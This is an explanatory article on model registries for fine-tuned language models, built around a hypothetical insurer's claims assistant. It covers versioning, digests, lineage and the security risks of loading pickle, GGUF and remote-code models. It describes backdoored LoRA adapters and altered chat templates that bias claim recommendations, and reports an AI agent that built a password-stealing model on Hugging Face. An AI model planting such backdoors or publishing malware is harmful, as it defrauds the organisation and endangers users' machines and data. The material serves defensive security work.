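# Model registries for fine-tuned language models: secure loading, version control, evaluation and access control

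## What is a model registry, and what does it hold?

A model registry is the system an organisation uses to store its trained machine-learning models, record their versions and test results, and mark which version should run in production, the live service that staff or customers use. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, describes the registry in its *Model registry* documentation as much like a specialised database, holding each version alongside its performance metrics, validation results and data lineage. Lineage is the record of which data, code, settings and earlier model produced a version. Programmers have had equivalents for ordinary code for decades, but models need something more, partly because the files are enormous and partly because nobody can tell what a model will do by reading it.

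As a hypothetical example, an insurer uses a language model as a claims assistant. When a customer reports a burst pipe and submits a plumber's invoice, the assistant summarises the claim and recommends paying it, asking for more evidence or passing it to an investigator. An employee makes the decision, but on busy days mostly follows the recommendation. Version 7 of the assistant is in production, and version 8 is about to replace it.

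### The files that make up a model

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The claims assistant starts from a base model with 8 billion weights, which its developer published for anyone to download. At two bytes each, they take up 16 gigabytes. The insurer then fine-tunes the base model, which means training it further on narrower data, in this case old claims and experienced handlers' decisions on them.

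Fine-tuning could adjust all 8 billion numbers, but then every new version would be another 16 gigabytes. The insurer uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA leaves the base model alone and learns a correction to some of its weight matrices, the large grids of numbers that do most of the model's work:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

Here W is the original matrix and W' is the one the model effectively uses. B is a tall, thin matrix with r columns and A is a short, wide one with r rows, so their product has the same shape as W but comes from far fewer numbers. Before training, the team picks the rank, r, and α, which scales the correction. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 numbers. For a rank-16 adapter, B and A have 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the original.

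Suppose the insurer adapts two matrices of that size in each of the model's 32 layers. The adapter then has about 8.4 million numbers and takes up about 17 megabytes, which is roughly a thousandth of the base model's size and small enough to email. The low rank limits what kinds of correction the adapter can express, but the adapter can still change how the model treats a claim.

To save memory, the insurer's servers run a quantised copy of the base model, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 rounds each weight to one of sixteen levels and shrinks the model from 16 gigabytes to a little over 4. The rounding changes some answers, usually not by much, so testing the full-precision model doesn't exactly test the model that customers get.

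Three smaller files come with the weights. The tokenizer splits text into words and pieces of words and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. The weights only make sense with the vocabulary used in training. If two entries were swapped, the model could read "approved" where the customer wrote "denied". The configuration holds the model's dimensions and, often, defaults for generating text, such as how much randomness to allow. An adapter has its own configuration, which includes α. Doubling α there doubles the adapter's correction without changing a byte of the file that holds the adapter's weights.

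The chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads, with markers to show where each turn begins. It can also insert the same text into every conversation. Someone could add a line telling the assistant to treat invoices from one repair firm as already verified, and the assistant would probably comply, even though its weights hadn't changed. So the insurer has to keep track of the whole set of files, because a record of only the adapter leaves out most of what determines the assistant's answers.

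In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) distinguish two kinds of artifact (any file that belongs to a model version). Some, such as chat templates, contain explicit logic that an engineer can read to work out what they do. Others, such as adapters and quantised copies, are products of training, and inspecting their numbers (8.4 million decimals in the insurer's adapter) does not reveal their behaviour. An organisation has to rely on testing these trained files and knowing where they came from, and it keeps both kinds of evidence in the registry.

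Cesarano and Monperrus also point out that an adapter depends on its particular base model, and that no existing tool tracks and enforces this dependency. The insurer's adapter will fit any model whose matrices have the right dimensions, so a server that pairs it with the wrong base may well start without an error and give worse advice.

### What a registry adds to a folder of files

Most registries have four parts. A file store, usually ordinary bulk cloud storage, holds the artifacts. A database holds the metadata, such as version numbers, test scores, lineage, and who registered each version and when. A programming interface lets training pipelines and servers register, look up and download versions automatically. A permission layer checks what each user may do. For example, the registry from Snowflake, a cloud data company, lets customers allow a role to run a model but not see its weights.

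A registry can be simple. Engineers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute fine-tune models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters, and their paper *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a registry that consists of structured text files and has no database. Large models can exceed a registry's file size limit. GitLab's limit is 5 gigabytes per file, so the insurer would have to upload its base model in at least four pieces.

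A plain file bucket, which is a folder in cloud storage, has the first of the four parts and usually some version of the last. It returns whatever file is stored under a given name. If a colleague overwrites the adapter, the next server to start will load the new one, and the old one is gone unless someone has turned on version history. An experiment tracker logs every training run with its settings and scores, and a team may go through hundreds of runs to get one model worth keeping. The registry holds the few models that somebody chose to keep and marks the one in use. Many products work as both a tracker and a registry.

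Cesarano and Monperrus write that trackers and registries contribute "metadata and indirection". Indirection means that production code requests a model by a stable name, and the registry looks up the version that name currently refers to. *Model Gateway* (2025) describes a model platform for drug discovery. Scientists there had to edit the version number in their own code whenever a model changed, so the platform lets the model's owner pick a default version for everyone who requests the model. Many registries offer aliases for the same purpose, which are movable labels such as "production" that point to one version at a time. Defaults and aliases are convenient, but one small edit to them changes what every user runs.

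### The main kinds

MLflow, the standard open-source example, combines an experiment tracker and a registry, and an organisation can run it on its own machines. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which MLflow handles training records and the registry, while DVC, a tool that tracks versions of large files alongside code, handles the data. *Operationalizing Document AI* (Fehlis, Bengfort and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this sort that does work similar to an insurer's. It processes thousands of multi-page documents an hour and sorts the pages by comparing them with an index of examples. New versions of the index arrive through MLflow's registry, so the team can retrain without changing the code. GitLab has made its own registry accept requests from MLflow's client software, which suggests that developers use MLflow widely.

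Cloud providers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, sell registries as part of larger services. In Snowflake's registry, a model is an object in the customer's database, like a table. The documentation describes four ways to mark the production version, including changing a default and copying the model into a separate area for production.

Container registries are older than any of these. They store container images, which package server software with everything it needs to run. The Open Container Initiative (OCI) maintains the image format as an open standard that also supports other kinds of file, so some teams now store models alongside the software that serves them. Docker Hub, the best-known container registry, hosts language models in this format.

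OCI registries identify each file by its digest, a short fingerprint computed from the file's bytes that changes if any byte changes. Matching digests show that two files are identical, but not whether they are any good. Each version has a manifest that lists all its files and their digests, and a signature on the manifest is cryptographic proof that the holder of a given key or identity approved it. A server that checks signatures can refuse files that nobody approved, provided that no unauthorized person has obtained the key.

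The public registry is the Hugging Face Hub, where the insurer got its base model. Each model on the Hub has a repository with a history of changes, much as code does. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the Hub had more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 18 million users, with more than 200,000 companies among its customers. According to *AI4EOSC* (2025), a description of a European cloud platform for research, the metadata in general-purpose repositories is often thin and unstructured, and the repositories are often disconnected from the training process, so users cannot assess a model's full lineage. The insurer can confirm that it downloaded the bytes the developer published, but it mostly has to take on trust how the developer produced them.

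Nvidia agreed on September 3, 2026 to buy Hugging Face, which runs the Hub, for about $12.9 billion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the platform would stay open and would not require Nvidia hardware. Hugging Face had reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before to keep its independence, according to Nusca (2026), in *It's official*. The US Justice Department is examining whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The deal had not closed as of December 4. Nvidia aims to close it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). An organisation that keeps its own copy of a base model in its own registry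 would be less affected by the outcome.

### Version 8 goes into production

The insurer's new version gets from a training run to live claims in six steps.

1. A training pipeline fetches the base model and trains a new rank-16 adapter on the past year's claims. The experiment tracker logs the data, the code and the settings.
2. The pipeline puts the adapter together with the tokenizer, the configuration files, the chat template and a 4-bit quantised copy of the base model.
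3. The pipeline uploads all of this to the registry, which files it as version 8 and stores the digests and the lineage.
4. An evaluation job runs version 8 on claims whose correct outcome the handlers already know, and writes the scores into the version's record. These tests are part of the release gate, the set of checks that a version must pass.
5. A reviewer reads the scores, signs the manifest and moves the "production" alias from version 7 to version 8. This is promotion.
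6. The serving system, the software that loads the model and answers requests with it, asks the registry for "production", downloads version 8 and starts work. Version 7 stays in the registry in case the insurer needs a rollback, a return to the earlier version.

Real pipelines, even careful ones, are less tidy than this. At the Shenzhen institute, each of five stages, from training through to evaluation, writes a record of what it used, and one copy stays with the files it describes. The engineers adopted this because a running model's name and network address identify only where requests go, and the weights behind that name can change from one week to the next. But *SLAI T-Rex* also shows gaps in these records. The evaluation stage will run without a reference to the deployed model, and then nobody can automatically trace the scores to particular weights. Some of the links between training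 runs rely on matching file paths, which show only that two runs used the same location, and somebody may have replaced the file in between.

### What an intruder can change

An intruder or a careless employee with access to the insurer's registry can change the files, the pointer to them, or the records about them.

The files are the obvious target. An intruder might replace version 8's adapter with one that contains a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, the new adapter might behave normally but recommend payment whenever a claim mentions a certain repair firm. A retraining job could also accidentally overwrite an adapter that has already passed its tests. Checking the files against their stored digests before loading catches both changes, unless the intruder could rewrite the stored digests as well.

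Changing the pointer takes less skill. Suppose the insurer withdrew version 5 because the model approved duplicate invoices. Anyone who can move the "production" alias can bring version 5 back, and each of its files will be genuine, with the right digest and a valid signature from when a reviewer approved it. An employee can also do this by accident, by mistyping a version number during a hurried rollback.

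The records are the easiest to overlook. If version 8 fails its tests and somebody edits the score, the reviewer will promote it in good faith. In Snowflake's registry, the model's owner can set the accuracy metadata with a single command, and the example in the documentation uses a typed-in value of 0.769. Allowing this is useful because test results often come from other systems, but it means the figure is only as reliable as the person or program that had permission to write it. An altered lineage record could also lead an engineer to pair the adapter with the wrong base model, or hide that version 8 was trained on claims data the insurer had no right to use.

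## How does a registry tell one version from another?

Production code can refer to a model in at least six ways, which differ in how much can change while the reference stays the same.

| Reference | Example | What can change behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text name | claims-assistant-final | Anything |
| Counter | version 8 | The files, if the registry allows edits or stores only their address |
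| Semantic version number | 2.1.3 | The files, for the same reasons |
| Alias | claims-assistant@production | The version it points to, by design |
| Git commit | 7c41e0b… | Nothing in the repository, but anything outside it |
| Digest | sha256:e93a… | Nothing in the files it covers, but anything outside them |

A free-text name is whatever the person uploading the model typed, and nothing ties it to the contents. A counter is better because the registry adds one for each new version, so version 8 must have come after version 7. But the files under a given number can often change. Users of GitLab's registry can add or delete files in an existing version, so version 8 on Friday may differ from version 8 on Monday. Other registries lock the version's record, but the record may hold only the files' storage address. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) gives the example of Google's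 Vertex AI, whose documentation describes its agent revisions as immutable. The locked fields hold storage addresses, so anyone who can overwrite the file at that address can change what the revision runs.

GitLab requires semantic version numbers, which have three parts. Developers raise the first part when applications that use the model must change too, the second for new features that break nothing, and the third for changes that need no action. GitLab's documentation uses a daily retrain as an example of the third kind and describes automatic updates to it as safe. They are safe for the format of requests and answers, but an adapter retrained on yesterday's claims might approve a claim that the previous one would have sent to an investigator. The insurer's software would accept either answer, so the insurer needs to test each retrain.

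References that people wrongly believe to be fixed cause more trouble than aliases, which are supposed to move. Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code, lets programmers label a release with a tag such as "v1.0.0" and later delete the tag or attach it to different code. Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2026), in *Mutating the "Immutable"*, compared archived snapshots of public repositories from 2016 to 2025 and found 10.2 million altered tags in about 189,000 repositories, only 0.41% of those with tags. Most of the alterations were deletions, but 626,008 moved a tag, and 68% of those moves changed the files the tag referred to.

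Git computes a commit's identifier from the files and their history, so the identifier can't later refer to different files. The same files can have several identifiers, because changing the date or author name produces a new one. Rapaport and colleagues therefore recommend referring to commits instead of tags. They also checked Nixpkgs, a large collection of recipes for building software, and found 32 packages that relied on altered tags. Nix stores the digest of the source code it expects. If the code behind a tag has changed and no saved copy of the original is available, the build fails, which is inconvenient but much better than silently building different code.

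A digest works for any file, in Git or not. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whether the file is a 17-megabyte adapter or a 16-gigabyte base model. The insurer's pipeline can also compute a digest of the manifest. Because the manifest contains the digest of every other file in version 8, a change to any of them changes the manifest's digest, so this one short string identifies the whole set of files. People can't read or remember it, so they also want aliases.

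### One restart, two models

The insurer runs two replicas, copies of the serving system that share the work. Each is configured to load "claims-assistant@production" when it starts.

At 2:00 p.m., a reviewer moves the alias from version 7 to version 8. Nothing changes for customers, because both replicas looked up the alias when they last started and still have version 7 in memory. At 2:20, replica B crashes, restarts automatically, looks up the alias again and loads version 8, while replica A keeps running version 7. From then on, the model that assesses a claim depends on which replica is free. A handler might open the burst-pipe claim and see a recommendation to pay, then reopen it an hour later and see a request for more evidence. Both replicas log the model as "production", and neither reports an error. This could last for weeks, until replica A restarts.

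If a replica looks up the alias separately for each file and the alias moves between two downloads, the replica could end up with version 7's adapter and version 8's chat template, a combination that nobody has tested.

The remedy is to resolve the alias once, before any replica is involved:

1. The deployment job looks up "claims-assistant@production" and gets version 8.
2. It reads the digest of version 8's manifest and writes that digest into the deployment's configuration.
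3. Each replica downloads the manifest with that digest, then the files it lists, and refuses any file whose digest doesn't match.
4. A replica that restarts reads the same configuration and loads the same files, wherever the alias points by then.

Versions 7 and 8 will still overlap for a few minutes if the job replaces the replicas one at a time, but the overlap is planned, and the configuration shows which model each replica should be running. However, moving the alias no longer updates production by itself, so a person or program also has to start a deployment.

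The logs should contain the digest too. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend tagging every response with identifiers for the model, prompt template and settings that produced it, so that engineers can trace a change in behaviour to its cause. Azarang describes a real pipeline that approved a release based on fourteen evidence records, none of which identified the system they described. The only identifier that survived named a slot in the running system, and two different releases shared it.

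### What platforms record by default

Azarang's paper is mainly an August 2026 survey of the documentation of 47 software delivery platforms. Twenty are general tools for building and releasing code, and 27 serve models or agents, including MLflow, Hugging Face, Amazon SageMaker and the OpenAI and Anthropic platforms. Each platform received a grade for each of four kinds of record, for 188 grades in all. The grade was "default" if the platform keeps the record whenever someone uses the relevant feature, "opt-in" if the user must turn something on, and "absent" if the documentation doesn't describe it. A second pass then redid every grade without access to the first pass's results.

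One of the four records is a digest of the whole configuration that determines behaviour: the model version, instructions, tool definitions, and retrieval and runtime settings. Azarang also checked separately whether platforms give most or all of this configuration a fixed version number or name. The results for the 27 model and agent platforms were:

| Record | Default | Opt-in | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
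| Digest of the model or other deployed file | 7 | 2 | 18 |
| Numbered or named version of the configuration | 16 | 2 | 9 |
| Digest of the whole configuration | 0 | 2 | 25 |

None of the 20 general tools records a digest of the whole configuration either, so the count is zero out of 47. Some platforms come close. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, computes a digest of the weights, template, system prompt and parameters, but not of the serving configuration. Hugging Face identifies the state of a repository by its commit, but its hosted servers load the newest commit unless the user specifies another.

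The figure of zero is the best-supported number in the survey. The two passes gave the same result on that record for 43 of the 47 platforms. In the other four cases, the digest was graded as default in the first pass but not in the blind pass, and Azarang used the stricter reading. The figure of 16 is less certain, since the two passes matched on only 21 of 27 platforms. Azarang treats it as an upper bound because vendors may promise more than their products do.

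The survey covers only documentation, and nobody tested what the platforms store. Anthropic's Claude did the grading in both passes, under written rules, so the passes may share some mistakes. Azarang, the sole author, settled the disagreements. The results will date quickly. For instance, OpenAI had scheduled its versioned prompts and agent builder to shut down on November 30, 2026.

An insurer that wants a digest of the whole configuration will probably have to build one itself. It can add a file of serving settings to the manifest, but it has to choose which settings to include. Test and production servers have different addresses and labels, so if the manifest included those, the tested system's digest would never match the live system's. Azarang solves this by declaring in advance which parts must match and which are expected to differ.

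### Where the 40.87% figure comes from

Azarang argues that version numbers aren't enough, but cites a figure that the results section of its source doesn't support. The figure comes from the abstract of *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024), which says that 40.87% of changes to model weights on the Hugging Face Hub appeared in neither the model's name nor its documentation.

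Ajibode and colleagues collected 196,211 language models from the Hub on March 17, 2024, and kept the 52,227 whose base model and size their scripts could identify. They counted 1,282,874 file changes in the histories of these repositories, of which 524,419 (40.87%) were changes to weight files. This percentage does not measure how many weight changes went undocumented.

The researchers also searched the models' names for a "v" followed by a number, and 3,471 names (6.64%) had one. Dividing 3,471 by the 524,419 changes to weight files gives 0.66%, which they present as the proportion of weight changes reflected in a name. This would make the problem look far worse than the famous figure does, but the comparison is loose because it sets names against file changes, and a model stored in several pieces could register several changes for a single update. The search also misses names such as "ggml-vicuna-7b-1.1",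 which has a version number but no "v". Still, the data show that weights on the Hub change often, with about ten file changes per model on average, and that few names have a version number. Where names did have one, the kinds of change behind major and minor numbers didn't differ significantly.

Many people who use these models would not notice a change. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 open-source projects that rely on models from Hugging Face or PyTorch Hub, a similar service, and found that only 47 (12%) specified a version. Some of those may have used a tag, which can be moved to a different version, so the share with a fixed reference could be lower.

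### Abandoned account names

A model's name on the Hub consists of its owner's account name and the model's own name. After an owner deletes their account, anyone can register the account name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, shows how an attacker could exploit this.

If the owner deletes the account, downloads fail until an attacker registers the name and uploads a model under it, so users have a chance to notice. An attack is harder to notice if the owner transferred the models first, because downloads never fail. Suppose a larger company buys the developer of the insurer's base model, moves the models to its own account and deletes the old account. The Hub redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the insurer's training pipeline keeps working and nobody updates it. If an attacker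 then registers the old account name and uploads a model with the same name as the original, the redirect stops and the pipeline downloads the attacker's model.

Saraf and Balassiano tested whether an attacker could reuse abandoned account names on two cloud platforms, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered models from the Hub whose owners had deleted their accounts. For each platform, the researchers registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model containing code that gave them remote control of the machine running it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names open to reuse. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose owners' accounts no longer exist, but anyone who downloads models by name alone is still at risk.

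The remedy is to pin the download to a commit, which takes one extra setting, "revision", in Hugging Face's software. An attacker who takes over the name can't put different files behind the old commit identifier, so the download fails instead of fetching the wrong model. Pinning doesn't bring back a model that its owner has deleted, so the insurer needs its own copy, which Saraf and Balassiano also recommend for production systems.

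### What lineage has to record

A digest shows whether a file has changed, but not how it was made, so the registry also needs to record each version's lineage. For version 8, this means at least the digest of the base model, a fixed snapshot of the claims data, the commit of the training code, the training settings, and the software and hardware that ran the job. Cesarano and Monperrus would add release decisions, such as which tests a version had to pass and at what score, because a lower threshold can put a different model into production even if the training hasn't changed.

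*Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) describes yProv4ML, a tool that collects much of this automatically. It saves files such as model checkpoints and source code, settings such as the learning rate, and measurements that change during training, such as the error and power consumption. It can also track uncommitted code edits, which matter because people often change a script just before a run and forget about it. The tool writes its records in PROV, a standard format that links related items. For example, a training run "used" the base model and the claims data, and the adapter "was generated by" the run. An engineer can follow these links back from a bad recommendation to the data, or forward from bad data to every model trained on it.

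Records often don't link a dataset to the models trained on it. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators. They recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. But as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, no software connected the dataset to those models, so nobody could list them.

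Running the training again with the same data, code and settings usually doesn't produce the same file, so an organisation can't rely on it to check or recover a model. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of an addition can affect the answer. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor splits large sums into many parts and may combine them in a different order each time. The differences are tiny, but each training step starts from the result of the last, so the two runs end with different weights.

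Engineers can sometimes force a fixed order on identical hardware and software, with some loss of speed, but a new driver or a different chip can undo this. So if the insurer loses version 7's adapter, retraining will produce a similar model with a different digest and perhaps different outputs for some claims. A mismatch after retraining doesn't prove that anybody tampered with the original. Records made at the time are therefore the only authoritative account of how a model was made.

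These records are sparse on the Hub. Ajibode and colleagues found that only 15.6% of the releases they studied included information about the training data. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), a survey of 50 people who publish models on the Hub and 95 who use them, suggests one reason. The publishers thought the most useful improvements would make releasing models easier, while the users wanted better documentation and a clearer view of what each model depends on.

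### What a rollback needs

To go back to version 7, the insurer would have to deploy version 7's manifest digest, wait for every replica to report it, and move the alias to match. Moving the alias alone would leave running replicas on version 8.

This works only if all of version 7's files still exist. The adapter is easy to keep, since ten old adapters would take up only about 170 megabytes. The base model is more likely to be missing. If the insurer moved to a newer release of the base model for version 8 and deleted the old one to save 16 gigabytes, version 7's adapter is useless, even if it loads on the new base without an error. The registry should block the deletion of a base model while any adapter that someone might still need depends on it. It should also store the quantised copy instead of relying on making it again later, in case newer software rounds the weights differently.

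The old configuration has to come back too. Programmers handle this for ordinary code with a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every component. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that AI systems need an equivalent that also states which parts belong together. For version 7 it might look like this:

```
base model         sha256:41c0…
4-bit copy         sha256:b7e9…   made from base model 41c0…
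adapter            sha256:d052…   requires base model 41c0…
tokenizer          sha256:09fa…
chat template      sha256:6c3d…
settings           sha256:e118…
serving software   sha256:7ab4…
output format      claims-summary 3
```

The last line is easy to forget. If version 8 introduced a new output format and the insurer updated its claims software to read it, the software may no longer be able to read version 7's answers. The insurer would have to roll back the model and the software together.

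An organisation that rents a model through a provider's interface has much less control. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that serve their own models and seven that host other people's. They point out that a provider can change the fine-tuning, instructions or filters without announcing it or changing the version number. According to Azarang, who quotes their results, no provider in the sample published enough information for an outsider to verify that it was serving the model described in its documentation. The customer can restore its own prompts and settings, but not a model the provider has stopped serving.

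## What can go wrong when a model file is loaded?

To load a model, a program reads the model's files and rebuilds the model in memory. The weights are only numbers, but the program also needs instructions for putting them together, and some formats supply those instructions as code that the program runs. Whoever wrote the file can then run any code on the machine that opens it, with all the permissions of the person or service account that opened it. On the insurer's training server, a malicious file could copy cloud passwords and thousands of customers' claims before the model is even used.

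A file can also do harm without taking over the machine, for example through an altered chat template.

File formats differ mainly in what the loader trusts, which means what it acts on without checking.

### Pickle

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions, and Python rebuilds the saved object by carrying them out in order. Most of the instructions make something simple, such as a number or a list. Others import a function installed on the machine and call it with arguments from the file. Many legitimate models need such calls because they contain custom objects that only a function in their own library can rebuild. But the same instructions can call the function that runs operating system commands. An ordinary pickle loader doesn't restrict which functions a file can call, so loading a pickle file carries the same risk as running a program.

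The danger of loading pickle files has been publicly known since 2011, according to *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025). Pickle spread anyway because it was convenient and PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, relied on it. In March 2025, 44.9% of Hub repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle model. Many also offered a copy in a safer format, but repositories with only pickle models still had more than 400 million downloads a month.

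Pickle is less common in newer models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, or 9.3%. This percentage isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, which includes models of any age, but the two suggest that most publishers of new models avoid pickle while a large stock of old files remains in use. The 929 repositories include some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, so a well-known publisher doesn't guarantee a safe format.

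### Weights-only loading

PyTorch can also load pickle files in a restricted mode called weights-only, which has been the default since version 2.6. The loader still follows the file's instructions, but it calls only functions on a short list that PyTorch's developers consider safe. The protection depends on those functions being safe, and loading fails if the file needs any function that isn't on the list.

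Some legitimate models need something that isn't on the restricted mode's list of what is allowed. Kellas and colleagues traced the instructions in 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that the restricted mode would block. People who want to use such a model have to extend the list themselves or turn the restricted mode off, and sometimes a library turns it off for them. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this for its models, one of which has been downloaded more than a million times.

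The researchers' own tool, PickleBall, analyses each library's source code to make a separate list of the functions that library's models could legitimately need. It blocks all other functions while a model loads. In a test with 252 benign and 84 malicious models, PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the benign ones and rejected all the malicious ones. Qin and colleagues later inspected one of the 84 and found it harmless, so that rejection was probably a false alarm.

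PickleBall blocked 51 benign models, 36 of them YOLO models, which recognise objects in images. Loading a YOLO model rebuilds parts of it with general-purpose functions that are also useful to attackers, so no list of function names can separate the two uses. An attacker could also try to do damage using only permitted functions, though this is much harder than when any function can be called.

### Safetensors

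Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 to avoid the problem altogether. A safetensors file starts with a header that gives the name, number format, dimensions and position of each matrix. Everything after the header is raw numbers, and the format has no instruction for calling a function. One entry for the insurer's adapter might describe a 16 by 4,096 matrix with two bytes per number, and the loader would copy those 131,072 bytes into memory.

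The loader therefore relies on the file for numbers and their layout, and it checks the layout. It rejects any file that the listed matrices don't fill exactly. As Düzgün (2026) points out in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, this leaves no room for a hidden program at the end. Independent auditors have also reviewed the format.

Safetensors protects the machine that loads the model, but the weights can still contain a backdoor that changes the model's behaviour. The format also does not secure the configuration, the chat template or any Python files stored beside the weights. It helps only if the software opens the safetensors file. Publishers who convert a model often leave the old pickle copy in the repository, where an old script may still load it.

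### GGUF

GGUF is the usual format for running quantised models on ordinary computers. A single file holds the weights, tokenizer, settings and chat template. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, 2026) counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on the Hub in April 2026 and estimated that the format accounts for about 89.5% of quantised models there. Base-model developers usually publish only the full-precision weights, and volunteers make most of the GGUF copies, so a user who trusts the developer may be running a stranger's file.

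Like a safetensors file, a GGUF file has a table that gives the position of each matrix, and the loader needs no Python instructions to read it. But the software runs the chat template every time the model answers. In 2024, researchers reported that llama-cpp-python, a tool for running GGUF models from Python, let a malicious template run commands on the host machine. Developers can prevent this by running templates in an environment that has no access to the rest of the computer.

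GGUF loaders also ignore anything after the last matrix, so an attacker can append a program there without affecting the model. The program does nothing until something else extracts and starts it. The defence is to calculate from the table where the last matrix ends and reject any file that continues past that point.

### Repositories with their own Python files

Some models have a design that standard software doesn't support, so the publisher includes Python files that define it. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading language models, is supposed to run these files only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. Turning it on means trusting the publisher and, unless the user pins a commit, anyone who later gains control of the repository.

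In November 2026, the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model on the Hub whose Python files stole passwords and keys from anyone who loaded it with the option on. An AI agent had built the model, and fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's keys, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The same account later posted a model with no weights, and the Hub displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no stolen data from real victims.

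Attackers don't need the option if they can persuade people to run a script by hand. In May 2026, a repository imitating OpenAI's Privacy Filter reached the Hub's trending list with more than 200,000 downloads. Its loader script installed password-stealing software on Windows, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

### When refusing consent wasn't enough

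Many companies forbid turning on `trust_remote_code`. In 2026, researchers disclosed several flaws that made this rule less protective than it seemed. The CVE numbers below come from a public catalogue of security flaws.

| Library and flaw | Affected versions | What could happen without consent | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, CVE-2026-4372 | 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, with the optional kernels package | The library downloads and runs a stranger's code | 5.3.0 |
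| Transformers, CVE-2026-5241 | 4.53.0 until the fix | The library mishandles the option for one model type, LightGlue | 5.5.0 |
| Transformers, CVE-2026-80047 | 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 | The library saves a stranger's code to disk but doesn't run it | 5.17.0 |
| Diffusers, CVE-2026-44827, CVE-2026-45804 and CVE-2026-44513 | Before 0.38.0 | The library runs a stranger's code | 0.38.0 |

CVE-2026-4372 was the most serious of the Transformers flaws. The library copied every field in a model's configuration into its own settings, including internal settings that could make it fetch code from the Hub. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in the 27 weeks before the fix. That figure greatly overstates the number of machines at risk, because the attack also required the kernels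 package, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5241* traces the fault to version 4.53.0, although the official entry lists every version before 5.5.0. CVE-2026-80047 is milder because the library still asked for permission before running anything. But it saved the Python file before asking and left it on disk if the user said no. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* warns that loading a trusted model later could then pick up the attacker's file.

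Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, found that the library checked for consent while downloading a model, then ran the model's code in a later step without checking again. In one of the flaws, a publisher could change the repository after the library had fetched and checked the configuration but before it fetched the remaining files. The gap lasted only about 0.3 seconds, but a popular model has so many downloads that some would fall within it. Pinning a commit closes the gap, because both requests then get the same version.

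Another of the flaws affected models in a local folder. The library skipped the check for these models because they needed no download. One Transformers feature similarly treated code in a local folder as trusted until the developers made the change recorded in SemanticDiff's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`*. This matters to any company that copies outside models into its own storage, because a malicious file remains dangerous on a local disk.

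Diffusers 0.38.0 puts the check where the code loads, which is the right place. But a large library has many ways to load a model, and each has to enforce the same option. The insurer would do better to leave the option off and also delete the Python files, so that there is no code to run if a check is missed.

### What scanners miss

Scanners look for dangerous function calls in a pickle file without running it. ModelScan mainly uses a list of forbidden functions, Fickling uses a list of permitted ones, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on the Hub, uses both.

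Qin and colleagues tested these three and their own scanner, DITTO, on 959 benign and 92 malicious pickle models.

| Scanner | Files successfully scanned | Benign files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns leave out files that a scanner couldn't process. DITTO works out what a file would do, without carrying out those actions, and then asks a language model whether they look like ordinary model loading. That lets it distinguish a YOLO model from an attack that calls the same function. The results are impressive, but the same team built the tool and assembled the test. The results also depend on which language model is used. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly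 simple demonstrations that did no real damage.

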